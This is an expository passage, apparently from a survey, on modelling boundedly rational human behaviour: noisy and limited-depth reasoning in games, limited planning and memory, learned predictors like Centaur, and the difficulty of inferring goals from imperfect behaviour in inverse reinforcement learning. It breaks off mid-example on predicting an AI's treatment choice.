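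This suggests combining limited depth with noise. For example, a level-1 Ann assumes that Bob chooses at random, so she expects $2 from heads and $0.50 from tails. Without noise, she always chooses heads, but with a β of 1 she chooses them 82% of the time. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that models with only noise predicted better on some data sets and models with only limited depth on others, but a model with both predicted best overall.

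The assumption about level 0 matters too, because all the higher levels build on it. If level-0 players in the guessing game favoured numbers around 70, level-1 players would guess 46.7 instead of 33.3. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) observes that almost all researchers assume that level-0 players choose at random.

The largest test suggests that the amount of noise depends on the game. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, recorded 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two options per player. They scored each model on a scale from 0% for random predictions to 100% for a neural network trained on the same data. The Nash equilibrium scored 24%, and a level-1 model with softmax noise and risk aversion scored 82%. A level-2 model scored 96% when a neural network adjusted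 the noise to each game. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised the score only to 97%.

People chose less consistently in more complex games, such as those where finding the equilibrium takes more steps or the options involve harder trade-offs. A complexity index based on such features also predicted slower and less confident choices in 500 new games, though the correlations were only about 0.23. A β fitted to easy problems will therefore overestimate how consistently people choose in hard ones.

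*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) likewise found that level-1 reasoning with softmax noise predicts first choices well across 466 games. Most of these first choices seem to involve little thought about the other player. People adjust when they play repeatedly and see the results, and in the guessing game their average guess moves towards 0, so a τ fitted to first attempts will be wrong within a few rounds.

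### Language models as players

Language models may need different parameters from people. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, they keep the same level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. Larger models open the guessing game with lower numbers, and beyond some size their reasoning moves towards the equilibrium and away from what people do. They are therefore poor substitutes for human participants in this game, and parameters fitted to people will predict their play poorly.

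Language models can also change how people play. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) studied people playing the guessing game against them. Someone who expects rational opponents has a reason to guess lower than she would against other people, even if she reasons no more deeply.

A designer who expects a mixed group should therefore model its members separately. Suppose five people average 33.5 and five large language models all guess 0. The group's average is 16.75 and the winning number is about 11, half of what a cognitive hierarchy model would predict if it applied a τ of 1.5 to everyone.

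## Modelling specific limits, and learning them from data

A softmax model gives the chance of a mistake but not its cause, and an observer often needs the cause. For example, suppose Ann walks five blocks straight to the station, where the ticket machine takes only bank cards. An observer knows that she has left her card at home, and before the walk he thought she was equally likely to want a train or to be meeting a friend there. If she wants a train, she should turn back at every block to fetch the card. A model in which she independently makes the wrong choice at each block 10% of the time gives this walk a probability of 0.00001, so the observer becomes almost certain that she is meeting a friend. But suppose that on 40% of her trips Ann doesn't think as far ahead as buying the ticket. One lapse then explains all five blocks, and the probability that she wants a train is 0.4/(0.4 + 1),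 or 29%.

### Planning part of the way

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled an agent that makes Ann's kind of mistake. It plans a little, acts, and plans again:

1. The agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will examine. Medium budgets are the most likely.
2. It searches for a route to its goal, usually examining the most promising situations first. If c is the cost of reaching a situation and h is a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal, the chance of examining it next is proportional to exp(−(c + h)/γ), where γ controls how random the search is.
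3. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the plan that leads to the last situation it selected, even if this falls short of the goal.
4. It carries out the plan and then searches again from wherever it is. It also searches again if something unexpected happens.

The observer's program needs the rules of the environment, a list of possible goals and the agent's movements so far. It starts with several guesses for each goal, each pairing the goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends these plans and gives more weight to the guesses whose plans match the movements. The total weight on each goal is its probability. Unlike the usual softmax method, the program doesn't have to work out the best action for every situation.

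The main test was a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a short-sighted agent may use its only key on the first of two doors and get stuck. Eight people watched ten paths, six of which included backtracking or failure, and judged which gem the agent wanted. The planning model's probabilities correlated with their average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model.

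The results on accuracy are less clear. Three quarters of the way along the path, the planning model ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The softmax method did so 33% of the time, no better than chance, because it ran out of time before it had worked out the best actions. A second softmax program, which was told in advance which situations the agent would visit, reached 80%. It also beat the planning model at this stage in the other three test domains (a taxi task, a word puzzle and attacks on computer servers). The planning model's advantage in accuracy therefore came mostly from needing less computation. The planning model gave the true goal a higher probability than the second program did in three of the four domains, but it was favoured because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had used it to generate the imperfect paths.

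They also tried the program on agents that didn't fit its assumptions. With paths from five people, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the word puzzle, compared with 73% and 87% for paths from the assumed model. Accuracy in the maze fell to 53% when the agents gave up searching much sooner than in the assumed model.

### Wrong goals and slips

Someone can also plan well for the wrong goal, or make a good plan and carry it out clumsily. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the planning model. At each step, the agent's goal has a small chance of changing to a similar one, or changing back, and the agent has a small chance of doing something other than what it planned.

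In their word puzzle, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one case, it wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". The 27 people whose judgments they analysed recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in place, and the extended model inferred it at the same point. The softmax model favoured "reap", because the agent could get from "paer" to "reap" in fewer moves than to "pear". In the maze, 18 people recognised that an agent wanted the red gem even as it used up the key it would need later. The softmax model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

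Across 16 paths in each domain, the extended model's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the word puzzle, higher than any of the simpler models. Alanqary and colleagues fitted each model's settings to these same judgments, but the extended model also did better at most other settings. A bigger limitation is that they designed the paths to contain the three kinds of mistake their model includes.

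Softmax did slightly better when the agent in the maze took only a few false steps. It also did well on planning mistakes in the word puzzle, which the agent usually corrected within one or two moves. A designer can therefore keep softmax, the simpler model, where people soon correct their mistakes, but it fails where one misunderstanding produces a long series of wrong actions.

All these correlations measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about the agent. Such agreement may help an assistant that has to explain its guesses to people, but an assistant whose guesses have to be right needs to be tested against the agents' actual goals.

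### Inferring how much someone computes

Under softmax, the chance of a mistake depends only on the values of the options. The model predicts as many mistakes when the best option is obvious as when it takes a long search to find, provided that the payoffs are the same. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead assume that each person runs a known search procedure for an unknown number of steps. If b is the number of steps, the probability of an action is

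P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action | b)

where the sum runs over all the budgets. The program receives records of actions and infers how common each budget is in each group of people. It can also infer what they value. The search procedure must have an answer ready after every step, so that one long run also supplies the answers for all the smaller budgets.

For example, suppose a chess position contains a pawn that is a trap. Players who look one move ahead take it 90% of the time, and players who look three moves ahead take it 10% of the time. If everyone in a group looks either one or three moves ahead, and the group takes the pawn 70% of the time, then 75% of its members look one move ahead, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

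Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents with search budgets of 1 to 20 steps, each looking for the best of five exits from a maze. It predicted the next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for softmax, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. But these agents followed the method's assumptions exactly.

The method's advantage was much smaller on data from real people. In a language game with 46,994 rounds, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of times the players reasoned about how the other would interpret or choose words. When the researchers fitted a separate budget to each of six skill levels, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for softmax. With separate budgets for easy, medium and hard rounds, it scored 82.7%, slightly below softmax at 83.5%.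 A model without this reasoning scored 83.3%. In chess, the method predicted about 44.2% of moves, while an alternative model that varied how far players relied on search rather than habit predicted between 43.6% and 43.8%.

The inferred budgets may be more useful than the predictions. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, although the method doesn't require them to. That pattern partly answers the worry that a researcher can explain any behaviour by choosing a convenient penalty for thinking. It doesn't prove that stronger players search longer, because the chess model evaluates positions the same way for everyone and may infer a larger budget for a player who judges positions better without searching longer.

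### Imperfect memory

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on false or incomplete beliefs. Its example is someone who looks for her phone in odd places because she has forgotten where she last used it.

The simulated agent sees an object, such as a ball, at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and has to walk to the arm that contains the same object. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. The agent applies Bayes' rule to its remaining memories, then makes a softmax choice. Like the people in resource-rational analysis, it makes the best use of a limited capacity.

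The agent's behaviour changes recognisably with θ. With perfect memory (θ = 0), it looks once and goes straight to the right arm. At θ = 0.4, it stays for several looks, because a single memory has an 8% chance of lasting five steps (0.6⁵), while the chance that at least one of three separate memories lasts is about 22%. At θ = 0.7, it forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, looking is useless, so it guesses.

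The observer's program has the maze, a model of how forgetting works, and the agent's observations and actions. From these, it infers θ and what the agent currently believes. It keeps many possible values of θ and, for each, many possible sets of surviving memories, and it reweights them all after every action. After 100 steps, its average estimate of θ was off by 0.0087. In one run, it took a while to distinguish a θ of 0.4 from 0.6, because the two produce similar actions.

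Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the agent of what it had seen, or tell it where to go, which carried a larger penalty than a reminder. The assistant rarely helped agents with good memories. It often reminded moderately forgetful agents, and it gave directions to the most forgetful, who would have forgotten a reminder immediately. A softmax model can't support this choice, because its β captures how often someone goes wrong but not whether a reminder would help.

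These results all come from simulations in which the program already had the correct model of forgetting and only had to find the right parameter value. Real people may remember the ball but confuse the two arms, or write things down. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

In a sequel, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider a different limit, which is how much of a suggestion the user can check. A programmer may reject a good rewrite of her code because it would take too long to read. In their model, the probability that she accepts is

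P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(gain − ρ × g(d))))

where d measures how much the proposal would change, g(d) is the resulting burden of checking it, ρ is how much this burden puts her off, and κ is how consistently she responds.

In one of their examples, the gain equals d, the burden is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The user then accepts 62% of changes of size 1, 50% of changes of size 2, and only 18% of changes of size 3. Yet her response to a change of size 3 gives about three times as much information about ρ as her response to one of size 2, because her responses to large changes are much more sensitive to ρ. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one that the user will probably reject. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted will therefore learn less about what she can check.

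### Learning departures from rationality

In each of these models, researchers had to guess the limit in advance. With enough records of people's choices, they can instead use machine learning to find how people depart from rational choice. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this for choices between gambles, using data from what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. They trained neural networks constrained to the form of established theories, such as expected utility, and gradually loosened the constraints to see which changes improved the predictions. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues used a neural network in a similar way in their study of 2,416 two-player games, as a benchmark for measuring how much the hand-built models missed.

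In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover most of experimental psychology with one model, Centaur. They rewrote 160 experiments as plain text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, and more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people. They then added 0.15% more parameters to the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 and trained the added parameters to predict the choices. Training took about five days on a single processor.

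The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and a score of 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Hand-built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
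| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised hand-built models in all but one of the familiar experiments that had such a model. Its lead was largest in the task with three options, but the hand-built model was a weak baseline there, since random guessing would score 1.10. On logical reasoning, Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

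Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make a series of choices, with its own earlier choices as input. In a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. In another task, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found in the population. This matters to a designer who wants to simulate a crowd, because a model of the average person would miss that mixture.

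### Shortcuts and explanations

Critics doubt that Centaur's scores show that it understands the experiments. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted much better than the hand-built models. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions entirely, or replaced them with an order always to press J, Centaur still beat the hand-built models on all four. When they deleted everything except the list of past choices, it still beat them on two.

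A simple habit could produce such results. If people repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a model that has learned only this will score 0.50, which is better than the hand-built models' average of 0.56. It can do this without any information about what the buttons do, but its predictions will be wrong when a change in the rewards gives people a reason to switch.

The order to press J is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict the participant, and the transcript still showed the participant pressing other buttons, so a sensible observer would conclude that this person was ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three altered conditions than with the original text, so it was using the missing information. Liu and Ding say that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

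Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. They trace this to the model's lack of basic human limits. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that established theories of the mind rule out some behaviour, such as remembering long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn this pattern as easily as the real one. They also note that nobody has given human participants the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads, so people and Centaur have not faced the same task.

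These are good reasons to doubt that Centaur explains human thought, but they matter less to someone who only wants predictions. Musslick (2025) argues that a simulator of participants can be valuable without explaining anything, just as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. But Musslick also requires a simulator to work beyond known experiments, and the implausible behaviour that Bowers and colleagues describe is evidence that Centaur sometimes doesn't. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes that anyone who interprets such a model's results has to examine its training data carefully.

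### Choosing between hand-built and learned models

A hand-built model can learn about one person from very little data. Zhu, Katt and Kaski's program needed fewer than 100 steps because it had only one number to find, whereas Centaur needed millions of choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, can match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants if researchers train enough added parameters. Larger models still did better in experiments unlike the training data. A company could therefore use a small model to predict how its regular customers will behave in a familiar shop, but it might need a larger one to predict how they will behave after a redesign.

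The planning model worked in both mazes and word puzzles because people can plan too little in either. But for each new domain, someone has to write down the rules, the possible goals and a rough measure of distance to the goal. Centaur can take as input any experiment that someone can describe in words, but users can't easily tell whether a new case is too different from the training data.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a description of the situation, such as "two keys open one door", into a formal model of the environment and of the agent's possible goals, beliefs and costs. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule to the agent's actions. The results matched human judgments better than when the language model made the final inference. The method removes much of the labour of building models by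 hand, but the modelled agents still make softmax choices, so it doesn't identify new kinds of mistake.

Hand-built models are also easier to check. If the memory model wrongly predicts that a user will go back to look at the ball, the designer can examine the rate of forgetting, the route and the assumed goal one at a time. She can also use the model to work out what the user would do after a reminder. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary networks trained on behaviour can't answer such questions, because no part of them represents a belief that someone could change.

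Doering and colleagues built a network that predicts where simulated pedestrians are going. The pedestrians choose among 24 places, some of which they wrongly believe are closed. The network first estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses these estimates and the path so far to predict the destination. When the researchers edited the preferences, the predicted destinations changed to suitable places. Marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, though the effects were more complicated. The network learned from the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which the simulator supplied. Records of real people's movements don't include their beliefs, so a designer would need another source, such as interviews.

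Researchers can also combine the approaches by using a learned model to improve a hand-built one. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a method in which researchers revise a simple model of a task until it predicts almost as well as Centaur. They look for missing causes in the cases that Centaur predicts well and the simple model gets wrong. But if Centaur's advantage comes from capturing a habit, such as repeating the last choice, the researchers may add that habit to their model and learn nothing about how people approach the task.

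### Language models expect people to be rational

A designer might use a general language model to predict what people will do. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested several, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do, taking the gamble with the higher average payoff more often. If most people prefer a sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4, a model that goes by average payoff will wrongly predict that they gamble, because the gamble pays $3.20 on average.

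People make a similar mistake about one another. Liu and colleagues found that the inferences language models drew from someone else's choices were highly correlated with the inferences people drew. A language model can therefore interpret people as other people would, and so seem to understand them well, but still predict their behaviour badly.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily solve this problem, since a model that is better at finding the right answer may also be more likely to predict that others will find it. In the guessing game, larger language models already play closer to the equilibrium and less like people. Ying and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched human judgments about agents unevenly and often failed to combine written rules with what the pictures showed. That task differs from predicting people's choices about gambles, and o3 is now an old model.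 A designer who plans to use a newer one should test it on recorded choices from her own domain, including many in which most people chose the worse option.

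## Working back from imperfect behaviour to goals and beliefs

An observer who knows what Ann wants and believes can use a model of her reasoning to predict what she will do. But often he knows only what she did and has to work back to what she wants. A shopping app, for instance, must use a record of purchases to infer what the customer would like. Machine learning researchers call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. One common approach applies Bayes' rule to each possible goal.

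To infer an agent's goal from its actions, the observer needs to know how probable those actions would be under each possible goal. The observer gets these probabilities from a planner, a model of how the agent turns a goal into actions. The planner might be softmax choice or one of the models of limited planning. To infer beliefs as well, the observer considers combinations of a goal and a set of beliefs. In both cases, a mistake in the planner can lead to a mistake about the goal.

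How much harm this does depends on what the observer will do with the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine that only has to imitate an expert may do well even if it is wrong about what the expert wants. But an assistant that will use its own methods to pursue someone's goals needs to be right about what those goals are.

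### One frequency, many preferences

Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee on 73% of mornings. Under softmax choice, the natural logarithm of her odds of choosing tea equals β times the difference in utility between the two drinks. Her odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the observer learns only that β times the difference is about 1.

| Assumed β | Utility of tea minus utility of coffee |
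|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 |
| −1 | −1 |

A negative β describes someone who chooses worse options more often than better ones. Watching Ann for another thousand mornings would give a better estimate of the 73%, but it would not separate β from her preference.

Prices help with part of the problem. If the café takes 50 cents off coffee and Ann then chooses each drink half the time, her preference for tea is worth 50 cents to her, whatever the size of β. But this assumes that she would rather keep her money. She would behave the same way if β were negative and she disliked both tea and money.

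### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that the problem extends beyond softmax. They describe a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and allow the planner to be any function from goals to behaviour. They also assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

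Their first theorem states that any behaviour is compatible with any goal. The proof takes only one line, because we can choose a planner that ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (shortest program length) and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any planner and goal that fit the behaviour also provide a program for producing it, since you can run the planner on the goal. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
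2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. In one, the agent wants nothing and its planner simply produces the behaviour. In another, the agent's only goal is to do whatever it in fact does at each moment. In a third, it hates everything it does and always picks the worst option.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is.

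If a planner pursues a goal well, you can also put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the goal to get a pair with the opposite goal and the same behaviour. This adds very little to the length of the program, so you can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from what she wants to avoid.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people's judgments of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and can even change when one person hears a new argument. It could be wrong in some cases. For example, the shortest program for a navigation app's routes probably contains a destination and a method for finding routes, so a search for simple programs might well find both. But the absurd explanation "it has no goals and runs this program" contains the same program and is about as short, so the search still gives no good reason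 to call the destination a goal.

A preference for simplicity can make prediction work despite the no-free-lunch theorems if the world is simple. It can't identify the right pair here because all the competing pairs predict the same behaviour, even though they differ in what an assistant should do for the agent.

In a more realistic example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one of the 990 hands that Bob might hold would beat hers, but he has been betting confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, having inferred from his confidence that he has the one better hand.

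An observer could learn more by watching Alice play when she can see Bob's cards, or by examining how she reaches her decision. The first method requires the further assumption that she is trying to get what she wants, and the second requires the assumption that the observer can tell which of her thoughts are about the cards and which are about Bob's manner.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

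People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as that others usually act roughly in their own interests. A designer therefore has to decide which assumptions are safe in her domain.

Some domains need only weak assumptions about how people decide. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) uses people's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty to infer how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose a doctor treats patients who have a 30% chance of a disease but not those who have a 20% chance. If she minimises expected harm, she must regard a missed case as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, doctors with quite different values would all treat exactly the patients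 who were ill, so their decisions wouldn't reveal how they weigh the two mistakes. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make preferences easier to identify, and that they can reveal the preferences even of people who don't decide optimally.

Observing several tasks also helps, up to a point. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several environments, but only for agents with a known kind of noisy rationality. If the planner is unknown, the observer can assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that the agent could still have the opposite goal and plan to do as badly as possible at it. To rule this out, they consider either assuming that the agent is close to optimal or first studying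 tasks in which its goal is already known.

Varying one feature of a task at a time can show whether a person's behaviour reflects a goal or a limit. A programmer who rejects an assistant's large rewrite of her code may dislike the new code or may not have time to check it. Zhu and colleagues built this ambiguity into their model of proposals. To help tell which explanation is right, the assistant could offer the same rewrite in small pieces. If the programmer accepts most of them, she probably rejected the large rewrite because it was too much to check.

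An assistant can also ask users what they want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who first asks for cake ingredients, then wants a vanilla cake for 12, and finally says it must be dairy-free. The paper's program uses a language model to propose possible goals after each exchange, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest. It matched users' intentions better than programs that didn't keep an explicit list of goals, although most of the users in these tests were simulated.

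What people say is behaviour too, so the observer needs a model of how they choose their words. Alice will tell Bob she wants to win his money whether or not she does. Stated preferences are better evidence when the speaker knows what she wants and has no reason to mislead, as with the shopper who can't eat dairy.

### A bias with a known structure

If the observer knows what kind of mistake an agent makes, he can allow for it. One well-studied bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly afterwards. A simple version is

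value = reward / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose an agent can have 10 on day 5 or 15 on day 6.

| When the agent chooses | Value of 10 on day 5 | Value of 15 on day 6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/7 = 2.14 | 15 |
| Day 4 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | either |
| Day 5 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 |

On day 0 the agent prefers to wait for the larger reward, but by day 5 it prefers the smaller one. This reversal can't happen in the standard economic model, where each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. The larger reward always comes one day after the smaller one, so the ratio of their values stays the same.

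An observer who used the standard model and saw only the choice on day 5 would conclude that a day's delay removes more than a third of a reward's value. At that rate, $100 in 30 days would be worth less than a tenth of a cent today, compared with about $3.20 under the hyperbolic formula.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this bias into a program that infers preferences. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so she evidently didn't set out for doughnuts.

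The formula explains her walk if each step counts as one unit of delay. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 and the café 15. The nearer doughnut shop is four steps away, the one on her route to the café is five, and the café is six. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 15/7 = 2.14 and the nearer doughnut shop has 10/5 = 2, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop on her route, the doughnuts have the higher value, at 10 compared with 7.5 for the café.

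Alice is a "naive" agent because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A "sophisticated" agent would foresee this and, if she valued the café enough, take a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. An observer who didn't account for temptation might think she likes walking.

The program applies Bayes' rule jointly to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise, strength of discounting and type of agent. When Evans and colleagues gave it three outings in which the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

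Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, 54% of whom thought the agent preferred the café, and they present this as agreement with the program. It is weak evidence, because a sample of 50 could easily give 54% if people were evenly split, and the program's 0.59 is not much more decisive. The result does show that people don't simply assume that someone likes best whatever she chooses most often.

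In two other experiments, people explained single outings. In the first, 120 people had already seen the agent go to the café twice and knew it had accurate information. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. Many suggested that the agent hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, or that it had set out for a noodle shop it didn't know was closed. The program and the people ranked the same three kinds of explanation as most plausible for each outing, and both ranked temptation below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. So the same walk supports different conclusions about Alice's preferences, depending on what else the observer knows.

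### What a wrong planner costs

More data can make a wrong inference worse. Suppose Alice prefers the café, but an observer thinks it equally likely that she values the café at 15 and doughnuts at 10, or the other way round. He sees her at the doughnut shop's door and assumes softmax choice with a β of 0.2 and no discounting. Each time she goes in, his odds on a preference for doughnuts rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After five visits, he is more than 99% sure that she prefers doughnuts, which is further from the truth than his original 50%.

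Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They simulated agents with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and inferred the agents' goals by Bayes' rule. Treating a biased agent as noisily rational sometimes made the true goal less probable than it was before any observations.

When the observer's program had the right model of the bias, though, it could learn more about the goals of a biased agent than about those of a perfectly rational one. This was true for every bias tested except one based on how people perceive gains and losses. Softmax choice shows how this is possible. A perfect chooser takes tea every morning whether she likes it slightly more than coffee or far more. A softmax chooser with a β of 1 takes tea 62% of the time if the difference in utility is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it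 is 2, so an observer can infer the strength of her preference from how often she takes coffee instead.

Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a simulation of cars merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goals. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by going off the road. When the observer modelled the drivers' planning correctly, it typically gave the true goal, out of four, a probability of 50% for the short-sighted drivers. For the others it typically gave 25%, which is no better than guessing.

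Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, assuming a planner with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming a noisily rational one. Designers therefore have good reason to look for the main bias in their domain even if they can't measure its strength precisely.

Another option is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents plan in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, then used it to infer which squares the agents wanted to reach. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an assistant would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred goals:

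| Simulated agent | Exact planner, assumed rational | Network, assumed rational | Network, assumed softmax | Network, learned from tasks with known goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 98% | 87% | 74% | 87% |
| Naive about temptation | 96% | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Short-sighted | 88% | 83% | 77% | 81% |
| Noisy (softmax) | 9% | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Naive and noisy | 48% | 53% | 77% | 99% |
| Average of all 12 agents | 72% | 67% | 80% | 90% |

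Learning the planner gave the best average, but the network only approximated planning, and for a rational agent this lost about 11 percentage points compared with exact planning. For agents with a bias and no noise, using an exact planner and wrongly assuming the agent was rational usually worked better than learning the bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming rationality can do well here because most of these agents eventually reach the best square, and an assistant that has identified this square can collect most of the reward.

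These results seem less alarming than those of Chan and colleagues, partly because the two groups measured different things. An assistant can collect most of the reward in a maze while being wrong about the value of every square except the best one. The harm from a wrong planner therefore depends on how much of the goal the assistant needs to know.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for every goal. They call a planner robust to a given error if the inferred goal is always within a set distance of the true one. The distance is 0 when two goals give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving. They conclude that very mild errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the inferred goal.

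A small oversight can reverse the preference an observer infers. Suppose Ann has tea on 51 of 100 mornings and coffee on the rest, and the observer infers a slight preference for tea. He doesn't know that the café had run out of coffee on four of those mornings. On the other 96, she chose coffee 49 times and tea 47 times, so the evidence slightly favours coffee. By Skalse and Abate's measure, a completely reversed preference is the largest possible error, however weak the preference is. The mistake hardly matters if the observer only has to buy her a drink, but it matters more if he uses the inferred goal to make a higher-stakes decision, such as which machine to install in her office.

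The guarantee fails if even one possible goal leads to a large error, whereas Chan and colleagues averaged over randomly generated problems, so both findings can be right. An approximate planner will often be good enough, but the designer can't assume so without testing it in her domain.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because he doesn't know what it believes about that situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an agent's past behaviour narrows down what it might do. They assume that an AI system chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

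In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two patients in every five naturally have good blood pressure. Of those two, one recovers with A and both recover with B. Of the other three, one recovers whichever treatment is given. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

The records can't settle this. They show what happens to the first two patients when their blood pressure is good, but nothing about what would happen to the other three if theirs were good too. The calculation takes three steps:

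1. B cures one more of the first two patients than A does, which gives it an advantage of 1/5.
2. Among the other three, the AI may believe anything from "A would cure all of them and B none" to the reverse. This changes B's advantage by anything from −3/5 to +3/5.
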